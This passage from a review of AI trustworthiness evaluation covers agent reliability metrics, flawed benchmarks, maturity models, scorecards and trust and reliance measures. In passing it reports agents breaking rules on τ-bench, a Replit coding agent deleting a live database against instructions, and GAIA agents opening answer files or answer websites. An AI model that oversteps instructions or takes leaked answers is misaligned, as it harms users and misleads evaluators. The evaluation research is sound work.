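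By the same arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku failed every time on at least 16 of the 19 tasks on which its runs agreed, so it succeeded every time on three at most. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on at least 18 of its 21. This number matters to someone who wants to hand over a task without supervising it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions, considers how often all repeated trials succeed. By that measure reliability improved a great deal, so the finding of slow progress depends partly on the decision to separate reliability from capability.

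The evidence for slow progress is stronger on GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists accuracy of 33% for GPT-5.2 and 63% for GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency of 0.58 and 0.60. Agents were also more consistent between runs in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

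The newest model in Princeton University's tracker is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The team reports that accuracy jumped again in the latest additions while reliability lagged, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 improved slightly on their predecessors on τ-bench but not on GAIA. However, GPT-5.5 scores higher than the plain version of GPT-5.2 on GAIA, 0.79 to 0.72, almost entirely because it is more robust.

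### Wording, faults and confidence

Paraphrased instructions reduced the agents' accuracy on GAIA more than technical faults did. Under faults, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, but with paraphrased instructions, the agents kept between 66% and 100%. GPT-5.2 kept 73% when the same questions were typed casually.

Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, but the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the printed code, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of faults survive all three attempts, so an agent would encounter an error in about 2% of its calls. Some paraphrases also changed the task. In one printed example, the original question refers to the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the paraphrase names Paris, which saves the agent some of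 the reasoning. A paraphrase that blurred a detail would make a task harder, and the automatic filter removed only leftover formatting and very short texts.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models doing best. Some of this improvement is a by-product of higher accuracy. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success, and the paper's plots show that agents on τ-bench are severely overconfident. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus the gap, which is about 88% for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, and 91% for GPT-5.5. Their confidence hardly changed while their success rates rose. The calibration score therefore depends partly on capability, although it accounted for most of the rise in overall reliability. The GAIA results are better evidence of restrained confidence. GPT-5.2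 scored 0.81 for calibration there with 33% accuracy, so its average confidence was at most about 52%.

The most accurate agent on GAIA, with 79% of answers correct, had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. Its user would get a fair idea of how often it fails but almost no warning of when it will fail. GPT-5.5 had higher discrimination than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (0.72 against 0.57), but there were only 16 failed runs to rank, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

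### Why safety stays out of the average

GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, even though it broke rules in 5 of 78 runs with an average severity weight of 0.6, which is worse than medium. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. Averaging it with three other high scores would hide those five runs.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would lose almost nothing in an average. They treat safety as a hard constraint, to be checked separately whatever the other scores are. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Because the overall score excludes safety, an agent could rank near the top with a safety record that should keep it out of service.

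### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

A behavioural profile is accurate only if the tests are marked correctly. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the checked τ-bench tasks lists the faults in the 24 tasks that the team dropped. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, some required cancellations that the airline's policy forbade, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed.

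For an earlier version of the paper, the team scored 13 agents on all 50 tasks and on the 26 checked ones. Dropping the faulty tasks raised the agents' average accuracy from 44% to 62% and their average predictability from 0.53 to 0.67. Average consistency stayed at 0.71 and robustness at about 0.94. For GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 67.7% and predictability from 0.65 to 0.78.

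Predictability scores fall most because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. If an agent rightly refuses a forbidden cancellation with high confidence, a key that requires the cancellation marks the refusal as a confident failure. Consistency scores can't reveal the error, because they are the same whether the key marks every run right or every run wrong. The size of the change can't be attributed entirely to bad marking, because the team removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, and the other 26 may be easier.

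Princeton University's team found errors in the GAIA set-up that had helped the agents. Agents could open a file containing the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website hosting the answers. A missing software component had also made every spreadsheet task fail. The final results come from a repaired set-up.

The consistency formula also needed correcting. The draft used an unsuitable estimate of variance, which gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs did not all agree. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing the draft, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Those figures are the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, which is useful to know but not comparable with the later scores.

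### Limits and objections

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also tested only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its commands) per benchmark, and another could produce a different profile. The language model they used to judge safety has reliability problems of its own. They also switched off deliberate randomness, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

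A larger gap is criterion validity. It remains open whether agents with better profiles fail less often, or less badly, once people depend on them. Rabanser and colleagues take three well-known failures, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, and name the metrics that could have given warning of each. However, they make this case in hindsight and report no tests of the three products.

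Rabanser and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that reliability is redundant, since an agent with 100% accuracy is automatically consistent and can be certain of every answer. They agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. The point about benchmarks is weak, because a new benchmark doesn't make a fixed job, such as handling an airline's refund requests, any harder. Accuracy on that job could rise until the remaining failures hardly matter. In their post, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% for autonomous work with high stakes, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. At 99.9%, an agent handling 10,000 refunds a day would still get ten wrong, and accuracy alone doesn't determine whether anyone can predict which ten.

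The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool, for example, shouldn't produce the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the dimensions or drop those that conflict with their purpose. That is sensible for a buyer with a particular job in mind, but it also lets a vendor choose the weights after seeing the results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal that adopts many of these metrics, prevents this by keeping the metrics separate and having testers set a minimum acceptable result before the runs begin.

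## Rating how a system was built and documented

Behaviour tests require a working system, but developers make many important choices long before they have one. By the time an autonomous aircraft is ready to fly, they have chosen its training data, set its hardware limits and decided whether its software will log what it does. An assessor can examine those choices as soon as someone writes them down, while they are still easy to change.

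Development records also help testers decide what to test. If the training images include no snow, the test plan should include it. Some problems hardly show up in a system's behaviour. An agent may pass every benchmark task while sending its users' questions to an outside company, or while its owner has no procedure for replacing the model when conditions change.

### Answers that change the test plan

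MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has drawn up a checklist for the Pentagon office in charge of developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being built. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) want testers to collect evidence throughout a project instead of at a single event. The checklist follows SEPTAR, an earlier MITRE effort presented by Pomales (2023), and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the same Pentagon office.

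One part covers "derived requirements", the detailed requirements a programme office works out from its top-level ones. The test lead goes through 14 items with the programme manager and other experts. Two cover whether users helped develop the requirements and whether they can report problems and correct the model. Four cover the period after delivery: activity logs, monitoring that shows when to retrain, a way to swap in a new model, and the means to deploy and sustain the system. Two set limits for the hardware and for what happens outside the model's safe operating bounds. The other six deal with bias, explainable models, secure data transfer, cybersecurity, privacy, and updating the requirements as the design changes.

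The answers determine what testers do next. If the requirements define the hardware's limits, the test plan should go up to those limits. If they don't, testers run the hardware until it fails and note what this means for its use. If procedures exist for swapping the model, an AI expert reviews the documents. If not, testers ask for a live demonstration of retraining and redeployment.

In the model-swap example, a team with a written procedure gets a document review, while a team without one has to demonstrate that it can swap the model. This is a weakness because a demonstration is the test most likely to expose a procedure that looks fine on paper but doesn't work. Asking both teams for a demonstration would fix this.

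Pomales and Charnetzki call their metric quantitative, but their slides contain no weights, totals or pass marks and describe the output as a set of recommendations. Leaving out a total score is probably better, because 13 yes answers wouldn't make up for the designers' failure to define a drone's safe operating bounds.

### Grading how much is known

Maturity models try to show how thoroughly a team did its work, which a yes or no can't express. They grade each aspect of the work on a series of levels. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels and five dimensions: performance characterization, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. An expert who knows the system scores each dimension separately for a particular user and task. To reach a level, the system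 must meet every criterion listed for it.

At level 1 of the performance ladder, nobody knows how well the system performs. At level 2, someone has measured it on a similar task. Level 3 requires systematic evaluation on the actual task and at least one estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 requires developers to know the performance in all relevant respects and to have measured how well people do their own job with the system's help.

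As Steinmetz and colleagues point out, these levels rate how well a system's performance is understood, regardless of how good that performance is. A detector that is right only 55% of the time could reach level 4 if its developers had measured that figure thoroughly enough. On the safety ladder, however, level 3 requires a system that actually blocks misuse. A full profile therefore combines facts about the system with facts about how well people understand it.

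Steinmetz and colleagues scored two examples. In one, an analyst who checks compliance with nuclear non-proliferation agreements asks ChatGPT science questions. This version of ChatGPT used GPT-4, which is now outdated. In the other, a seismologist uses PhaseNet, a neural network that picks out seismic waves in data from ground sensors in Italy.

| | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 |
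| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT was rated level 2 because it had done well on general science questions but its performance on nuclear science was largely unknown. It scored 1 on transparency because its weights are private, although it can explain its answers when asked. PhaseNet received a 3 because tests on the Italian data had shown that it finds about 80% of the signals, plus or minus 5 percentage points. Its developers had also identified and measured some bias, but its robustness had not been measured, so it stayed at level 1 on that scale. Seismologists use PhaseNet widely despite its three lowest grades, because it performs better than older methods.

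Some of the grading looks loose. The scoring chart lists warnings to users and seventh place on a public leaderboard of chatbots as evidence on ChatGPT's bias and robustness, but a leaderboard position does not seem to measure bias. Steinmetz and colleagues concede that the criteria leave room for subjective judgment, and they report no check on whether two experts would give the same system the same grades.

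Another group at Sandia National Laboratories, where most of the model's developers work, wants maturity levels that could support certification. Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, are concerned with AI that senses and acts in the physical world, such as drones and medical devices. They propose a grid that crosses NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI with six stages of development, from requirements to monitoring, which makes 42 cells to assess. Their sample ladder for robustness has five levels:

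1. Developers try a few scenarios and make informal claims.
2. They document scenarios that cover the known operating conditions.
3. Measurements guide the choice of scenarios, and developers put numerical bounds on performance.
4. Statistical guarantees hold across the operating conditions, and monitors watch the system in use.
5. Mathematical proofs about the components combine into guarantees about the whole system.

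Darling and colleagues think that yes-or-no indicators from a document review work for after-the-fact audits but are not enough for machines that must cope with changing surroundings and failing sensors. They prefer measurements that can trigger an action, such as human review when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold.

The test case is software that detects drones in camera images. Real images of every aircraft type, terrain and kind of weather are expensive to collect, so the team generates synthetic ones. Several models classify each image, and the team measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. The team then generates more images like the ones that caused high uncertainty, retrains the models and measures uncertainty again. In preliminary results, the model was more often wrong when uncertainty was high.

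This is encouraging, but Darling and colleagues don't report how strong the relationship is or whether it holds for real images. This kind of loop could also reduce uncertainty about synthetic drones while real ones remained hard to detect. The result supports using uncertainty as a measurement, but it doesn't support the ladder of maturity levels. The team has not given the detector a maturity level, and says that how to turn a finding such as high uncertainty over forests at dusk into a robustness score is still an open question.

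### Forty-five properties, 14 without a metric

Grids like this need a measurement for every property, but many properties have none. The European Defence Agency's *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (2025), which European Union defence ministries approved in December 2024, defines 45 numbered properties in an annex. The five groups of properties cover general software engineering, security, safety, data, and model development. The paper uses the numbers as labels in its military use cases, attaching TAID-11 to a need for control over the AI and TAID-12 to a need for explanations.

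The entry under metrics is "None" for 14 of the 45, including predictability, usability and autonomy. Other entries are precise. Availability, for instance, is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for an average of 98 hours before failing and takes an average of 2 hours to restore has an availability of 0.98.

Many entries fall between these extremes. The advice for measuring bias is to "use a statistical approach". For balance in a dataset, the annex gives accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which measure a classifier rather than the data. The method for calculating a transparency score comes from a software company's blog, and the reliability metrics come from an article called *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*. The annex has no scoring rule or thresholds, so it is more useful for writing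 requirements than for grading a system.

None of these four instruments has a published validation study, and one of them, the European annex, has no scores to validate. Pomales and Charnetzki are looking for partners to run pilots, Steinmetz and colleagues offer only their own two examples, and Darling and colleagues present a research agenda.

### A scorecard from intelligence work

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, does have a validation study. US intelligence agencies already judge their analysts' reports by nine standards, and Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, apply the same standards to AI. A system should:

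- describe the quality of its sources
- express uncertainty
- separate evidence from assumptions
- consider alternatives
- be relevant to the customer
- argue logically
- explain changes from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use helpful visuals

A system gets a rating from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. A program that summarises reports would rate well for separating evidence from assumptions if it linked each summary to the reports behind it. It would rate badly on alternatives if it offered only one summary of thin or noisy data. Most of the standards measure how well a system explains itself. Even the accuracy standard, as Blasch and colleagues describe it, is largely about stating likelihoods clearly.

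In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2024), Salehi, Ba and colleagues tested the scorecard on two decision aids they built for the purpose. Each aid had one version designed to earn high MAST ratings and one designed to earn low ratings. The team included Blasch and Sung, two of MAST's creators.

The first aid, Facewise, compares the photo on an identity document with a second photo to determine whether they show the same person. Officers made their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's answer. The low version then showed only that answer and the document's expiry date. The high version added a confidence percentage, alerts about uncertain cases, a check for altered documents, and a page about the training data and how the algorithm reached its answer. Salehi and colleagues recruited 152 airport security officers at three US airports and excluded six for very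 slow or inaccurate work, which left 73 per version. Each officer judged 80 pairs of faces.

The second aid, READIT, groups and summarises documents. Analysts used it to search news reports from a fictional city for a terrorist plot, then wrote a 250-word report on their findings. The high version let them read the original documents, explore clusters of topics and consult a datasheet about the models. Of the 25 intelligence analysts recruited from the Department of Homeland Security, 23 took part; 11 used the high version and 12 used the low one.

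Afterwards, the participants rated their aid on the nine standards, here on a scale from 1 to 4, and filled in two standard trust questionnaires. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between versions.

| | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5* | 21.0 | 27.8* | 19.9 |
| MAST accuracy rating (1 to 4) | 2.82* | 2.42 | 3.18* | 1.92 |
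| Trust, first questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.62* | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, second questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Task performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

The high version of Facewise got better ratings than the low version on all nine standards, and the high version of READIT did on six. These results are less impressive because participants read a description of the relevant features next to each question, and for the low versions these descriptions often stated outright what was missing. One person's rating is also a poor guide to which version is better. Among officers who used the same version of Facewise, MAST totals had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, so two officers chosen at random from the same group would typically differ by more than the 5.5 points that separated the versions.

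Participants who gave higher MAST ratings also tended to report more trust, with correlations of about 0.6 for Facewise and nearly 0.8 for READIT. But the same people gave both sets of answers in one sitting, so anyone who liked the aid would probably have scored it well on everything. There is some evidence of this in the Facewise data. Across officers, each extra MAST point went with 0.12 more points on the second trust questionnaire, so the 5.5-point MAST gap between versions should have raised trust by about 0.66 points. The actual difference was 0.26, too small to rule out chance.

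Joint performance did not clearly improve. Officers using the high version of Facewise were right about 2 percentage points more often and took 2 seconds longer per decision. Chance could explain the difference in accuracy, and the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a gain of 4 or 5 points. With READIT, users of the high version wrote slightly worse reports, though 23 analysts are too few to show much either way. The high version's users also took about ten minutes longer, according to *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the team designed READIT.

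*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the face-matching algorithm's own accuracy as around 60% on the 40 hard pairs and above 95% on the 40 easy ones, so the algorithm alone would have got about 78% right. Neither version of the system seems to have helped officers do better with the algorithm than it would have done alone.

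### When the yardstick is trust

Salehi and colleagues set out to compare MAST with measures of trust, and they say its connection with trustworthiness is still an open question. A buyer told only that experts have validated a trustworthiness scorecard could easily miss this.

Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, yet officers rated the high version as more accurate and trusted it more. It might have deserved the extra trust if its confidence scores and alerts helped officers catch the algorithm's mistakes, but that should have noticeably improved their decisions, which improved only a little at best.

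Because MAST ratings agree with trust questionnaires, MAST is useful to a designer who already has good evidence that a system works and wants to know whether people will accept it. If MAST were used to choose between products, whatever makes users feel confident could raise a product's score. Cohen and colleagues turn the scorecard into a design method, in which a team sets target MAST ratings and revises its features until users' ratings reach them. In their analysis of READIT, the feature most closely tied to analysts' belief in the tool's purpose was its "About" tab. With so few analysts this is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a feature could raise ratings without making the system more accurate. Cohen and colleagues do advise teams to measure users' decisions as well. A more direct way to validate MAST would be to have people rate several systems with different, known error rates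 and check whether those with lower error rates get higher ratings.

### Good records, bad systems

The main objection to rating how a system was built and documented is that a well-documented system can still fail. The developers of a drone detector might record where every image came from, log every decision and write an excellent plan for retraining, and the detector could still miss a small drone against dark trees. Paperwork is also easier to improve than a detector. Darling and colleagues worry about "checkbox compliance", in which developers satisfy the criteria without improving the system.

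Defenders can reply that these ratings direct testing and do not replace it. That fits the MITRE checklist well, since testers complete it before they settle their test strategy and it leads to a list of things to examine. The fair way to judge the checklist is by whether test plans written with it find more faults, or find them sooner, than plans written without it. Steinmetz and colleagues likewise want users to see maturity grades alongside performance figures.

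The reply is weaker when officials treat the grade itself as grounds for approval, as they might with a certificate. Darling and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring measured performance bounds from level 3 upwards. But at those levels, most of the assurance comes from evidence about behaviour, and the rating mainly records how strong that evidence is.

A wrong rating can do harm even if it is used only to direct testing. Testers have limited time and will spend less of it on areas where the records look good, so a false yes draws their attention away from a fault. They could guard against this by checking a random sample of the yes answers on the working system.

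## Measuring trust with the people who use the system

Razin and Alexander think that grading a system's paperwork without meeting the people who will use it leaves out too much. Because they tie trustworthiness to the user's goals and surroundings, they want testers to work with users repeatedly. Much human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, starts from the same idea.

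Razin and Alexander ask whether a system can do what its designers, operators and commanders want when it is deployed correctly, and whether its intended operators can deploy it correctly. Evaluators cannot answer the second question with test images, and they need users even for the first, because users know what the job is. A system that performs a task with 93% accuracy is still unsuitable if its operator needed a different task done. The answers also go out of date, because models change and because people in a war quickly find new tactics and new uses for a system.

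Razin and Alexander say that nobody can test trustworthiness separately from users. That seems too strong, because a radar classifier makes the same number of errors on a fixed set of labelled tracks whoever is watching the screen. But a commander needs to know how often the crew and the classifier together make errors, and testing the classifier alone won't show that.

Trust can be divided into three kinds. Performance trust is the expectation that a system is competent. Structural trust is the expectation that it will keep to the laws, norms and ethics its user cares about. Affective trust is the expectation that it serves the user's goal. A driver may believe that a navigation app can find the fastest route, doubt that it keeps location data private, and not know whether it chooses routes to pass an advertiser's shop. A single question about how much the driver trusts the app would not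 distinguish these three judgments.

Razin and Alexander also warn against designing a system to win as much trust as possible, which vendors have a commercial reason to do. They cite Tesla, which in early 2022 was the company people trusted most to develop safe self-driving cars, but whose cars accounted for 91% of crashes involving self-driving features. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tesla had a great many such cars on the road and Razin and Alexander give no crash rate per mile for other makers' systems. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a better example of the danger.

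### What the questionnaires ask

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. A single-factor questionnaire gives one score for trust, which is enough to find out whether somebody trusts a system. A multi-factor questionnaire gives several scores and can help explain why. Razin and Alexander suggest using short questionnaires during a task and long ones before and after it. They also advise testers to measure behaviour, because people can only report what they are aware of.

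The most common trust questionnaire in AI research is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. It has 12 items, five expressing distrust and seven expressing trust, each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between the two sets of answers and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. If so, a researcher can reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

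In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for AI. They recruited 1,500 US residents online and kept the data from 1,485. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The bad chatbot said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car approached a crossing without seeming to slow for a pedestrian.

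| Video | Trust (1 to 7) | Distrust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe drive | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, pedestrian at crossing | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The questionnaire clearly separated good systems from bad ones, but the evidence for combining its answers into a single score was weaker. Scharowski and colleagues used factor analysis, which checks whether answers rise and fall together as a theory predicts. A model with one factor failed all three of their fit criteria. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust met two, but its error on the third was 0.103, well above their limit of 0.06. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which is strong but well short of −0.95. Answers within each factor were very consistent.

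They therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately. Someone who happily uses a chatbot to write poems but checks every scientific reference it gives might score 6 for both trust and distrust, which gives a single score of 4.3. A newcomer with no opinion might score 2 for both, which gives 3.7. Both single scores are near the middle of the scale, though the first person knows the system well and the second doesn't know it at all.

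The single score is also biased slightly upward for people who tend to agree with any questionnaire item. Because trust items outnumber distrust items, someone who answers 7 to everything scores 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. Separate trust and distrust scores would reveal this pattern, since both would be 7.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the split into two factors could be partly an effect of wording, since all the distrust items are negative and people sometimes misread negative statements. The contrast between the videos was extreme, so scores that distinguish a sound chatbot from one that gets the colour of the sky wrong may not distinguish 95% accuracy from 90%. Participants also only watched the systems and never had to rely on them. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) judged the same questionnaire more favourably overall.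 In two studies they found it valid and reliable for a range of AI applications, and they developed a shorter form.

Military testers have their own questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". The split is sensible, because a person who knows where a system fails can better judge when to trust it. But TOAST records only whether people think they understand the system, so a Patriot operator could have sincerely agreed with all four statements about understanding while misunderstanding the system.

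### A trust score that did not predict reliance

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores are associated with real choices. The 294 participants, recruited online, sorted bullets from empty casings and could leave the work to a simulated aid called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the other half. In the first round, participants could overrule Helper on each item. In the second, they had to either hand Helper four items at a time or sort all four themselves, knowing that each mistake would lose them between 1 and 100 points. Participants filled in TOAST before training and after each round.

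After the first round, scores fell among people with the poor Helper and held steady among people with the good one, as they should. After the second round, they fell in both groups, even though Helper was exactly as accurate as before. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds item by item.

The final scores were unrelated to reliance, with a correlation of −0.03, but reliance was measured in an odd way, as the slope of a curve showing how much more often people chose to do the work themselves as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. The result shows that TOAST did not predict how people react to rising stakes. It does not show whether TOAST predicts how much they use a system, which is the more basic question. The stakes were also tiny, since good play could earn at most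 an extra dollar.

### Two operators who agree equally often

Measures of behaviour record what people do, which can differ from what they say. The simplest is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the system's advice. To test whether the advice had any effect, researchers usually have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both.

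Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct, so researchers also calculate an over-reliance rate (the share of wrong advice that people follow) and an under-reliance rate (the share of correct advice that they reject).

Suppose two operators each classify the same 100 radar tracks as missile or aircraft, with an aid that is right on 80 of them. Before seeing the aid's advice, each operator gets 75 right. Each disagrees with the aid on 35 tracks, of which the aid is right on 20 and the operator on 15. Each operator then switches to the aid's answer 15 times. Operator A switches 14 times when the aid is right and once when it is wrong, while Operator B switches five times when it is right and ten times when it is wrong.

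| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 80% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 43% | 43% |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Right advice rejected | 6 of 80 (8%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| Final decisions correct | 88% | 70% |

Operator A does better than either the aid alone or an unaided operator, while Operator B would have done better without the aid. A log of agreements or switches would look the same for both.

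Operator A's final answer matched the aid's wrong advice on six tracks, but on five of them A had already made the same mistake, so the advice changed nothing. Two newer measures leave such cases out. Relative AI reliance is the share of decisions on which the person switched to the aid's answer, among those the person first got wrong and the aid got right. It is 70% for A (14 of 20) and 25% for B (5 of 20). Relative self-reliance is the share on which the person kept their own answer, among those the person first got right and the aid got wrong. It is 93% for A and 33% for B. Neither measure captures cases in which bad advice confirms a mistake that the operator might otherwise have noticed.

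*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used relative AI reliance, 13 an over-reliance rate and only eight an under-reliance rate, so results are hard to compare. The participants were novices in 20 of the experiments, the AI was simulated in seven, and most experiments measured one-off encounters, whereas Razin and Alexander ask for repeated testing with real operators. Outside the laboratory, a crew with a minute to decide will not record an unaided judgment first, and without one the switch fraction and both relative measures can't be calculated.

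### One number for calibration

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a single number to indicate whether a person trusts a model too much or too little. Their trust coefficient is based on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of answers reveals about another. Mutual information is 0 if the two sets are unrelated, and 1 if they always match and there are two equally common answers. The coefficient is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the model's predictions, divided by the mutual information between the person's decisions and the correct answers. A value above 1 suggests too much trust, and a value below 1 too little. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, still present the coefficient as a measure of trust.

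If missiles and aircraft are equally common in the example above and all mistakes are spread evenly between them, Operator B gets 0.28/0.12, or about 2.3, which correctly indicates over-reliance. Under the same assumptions, Operator A gets 0.28/0.47, or about 0.6, which indicates too little trust in the aid. A perfect operator, who followed all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice, would get 0.28 and appear even more distrustful.

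This happens because the coefficient equals 1, the supposedly ideal score, when a person agrees with the aid exactly as often as they are right. In a task like this one, they do so when they follow half of the wrong advice. High values are still a useful warning, but values below 1 could mean either that the person resists advice in general or that they are good at spotting wrong advice.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) raises a different objection, that the coefficient measures agreement and people can agree with a model without relying on it. It proposes showing people the task without the model's answer, then having them either decide for themselves or leave the decision to the model. This is a cleaner test of reliance, and it resembles an operator's choice to switch on an automatic mode.

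### How much of the work people hand over

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the work an AI tool took over, because accepting or rejecting advice poorly describes what a programmer does with the tool over several hours. Software records the person's screen and keystrokes, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps and mark those done with AI. For each marked step, a model then writes out the steps an average person would have needed without AI. If the recorded session has n steps and the version without AI has m, the score is (m − n)/m. Suppose a session has 10 steps, and two were done with AI but would have taken six steps each by hand. Then m is 8 + 12, or 20, and the score is 0.5.

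Padmakumar and colleagues set out to check content, construct and criterion validity, which is unusual in this field. For content validity, human judges rated more than 85% of the sampled imagined steps as plausible, and the imagined sessions resembled real people's work on the same task more than work on related tasks. For construct validity, the score fell when the researchers removed AI-assisted steps from a session, and stayed about the same when they reworded steps or used a different model.

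To test criterion validity, the researchers relied on earlier findings that people lean on tools more when they are short of time. Forty freelance developers built small web applications with AI tools of their choice, half in one hour and half in four. The average score was 0.451 in the short sessions and 0.308 in the long ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). Neither the share of code that came from AI nor the developers' own ratings of mental effort differed significantly between the groups.

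But the share of steps that were AI-assisted, a much simpler measure, did differ significantly between the short sessions (16.4%) and the long ones (9.7%, p = 0.03). Calculating that share requires no imagined steps, whereas the score depends heavily on them. The group averages imply that each AI-assisted step stood for roughly eight manual steps in the short sessions and five in the long ones. This difference may be real, since hurried developers handed over bigger chunks of work. However, the published checks mostly test whether the imagined steps look reasonable, while the score depends on how many there are.

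The Offloading Score also doesn't measure whether the reliance was wise, so Padmakumar and colleagues paired it with ten questions about how the finished program worked. Developers with higher Offloading Scores understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.145, which with 40 people could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 after the researchers set aside a cluster of 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code, but removing points that contradict a trend will strengthen it. Five of those 11 said they had used the tool for features they didn't know how to build, so heavy reliance may do less harm to someone who is using the tool to learn.

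### Persuasion and measured performance

A vendor can raise a system's trust score without changing its performance, much as the fuller display did in the MAST experiment with airport officers. Razin and Alexander describe research in which signs of transparency raised users' trust whether or not the system was transparent. They add that technology companies already use findings about trust to hold people's attention, with emotional triggers and rewards modelled on gambling. People can also keep trusting a system after seeing it fail. In one experiment they cite, people followed robots out of a building in a simulated emergency after seeing them make mistakes that could have killed someone.

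A trust score can't grade the system by itself, because persuasive design can raise trust without reducing errors. Razin and Alexander argue that testers should measure trust and trustworthiness separately and compare them. If a redesign raises trust but leaves the error rate unchanged, testers can tell that it made the system more persuasive, which they couldn't learn from either measurement alone.

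Comparing trust with performance is cruder than the phrase "calibrated trust" suggests, because the two scales have no common unit. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that answered every question correctly got a trust score of 4.57 out of 7. Nobody can say what score would be right for a system with 93% accuracy. Testers can check whether people trust the better of two versions more, and whether trust falls after performance does. For anything finer, they need to look at behaviour, such as how often people follow wrong advice.

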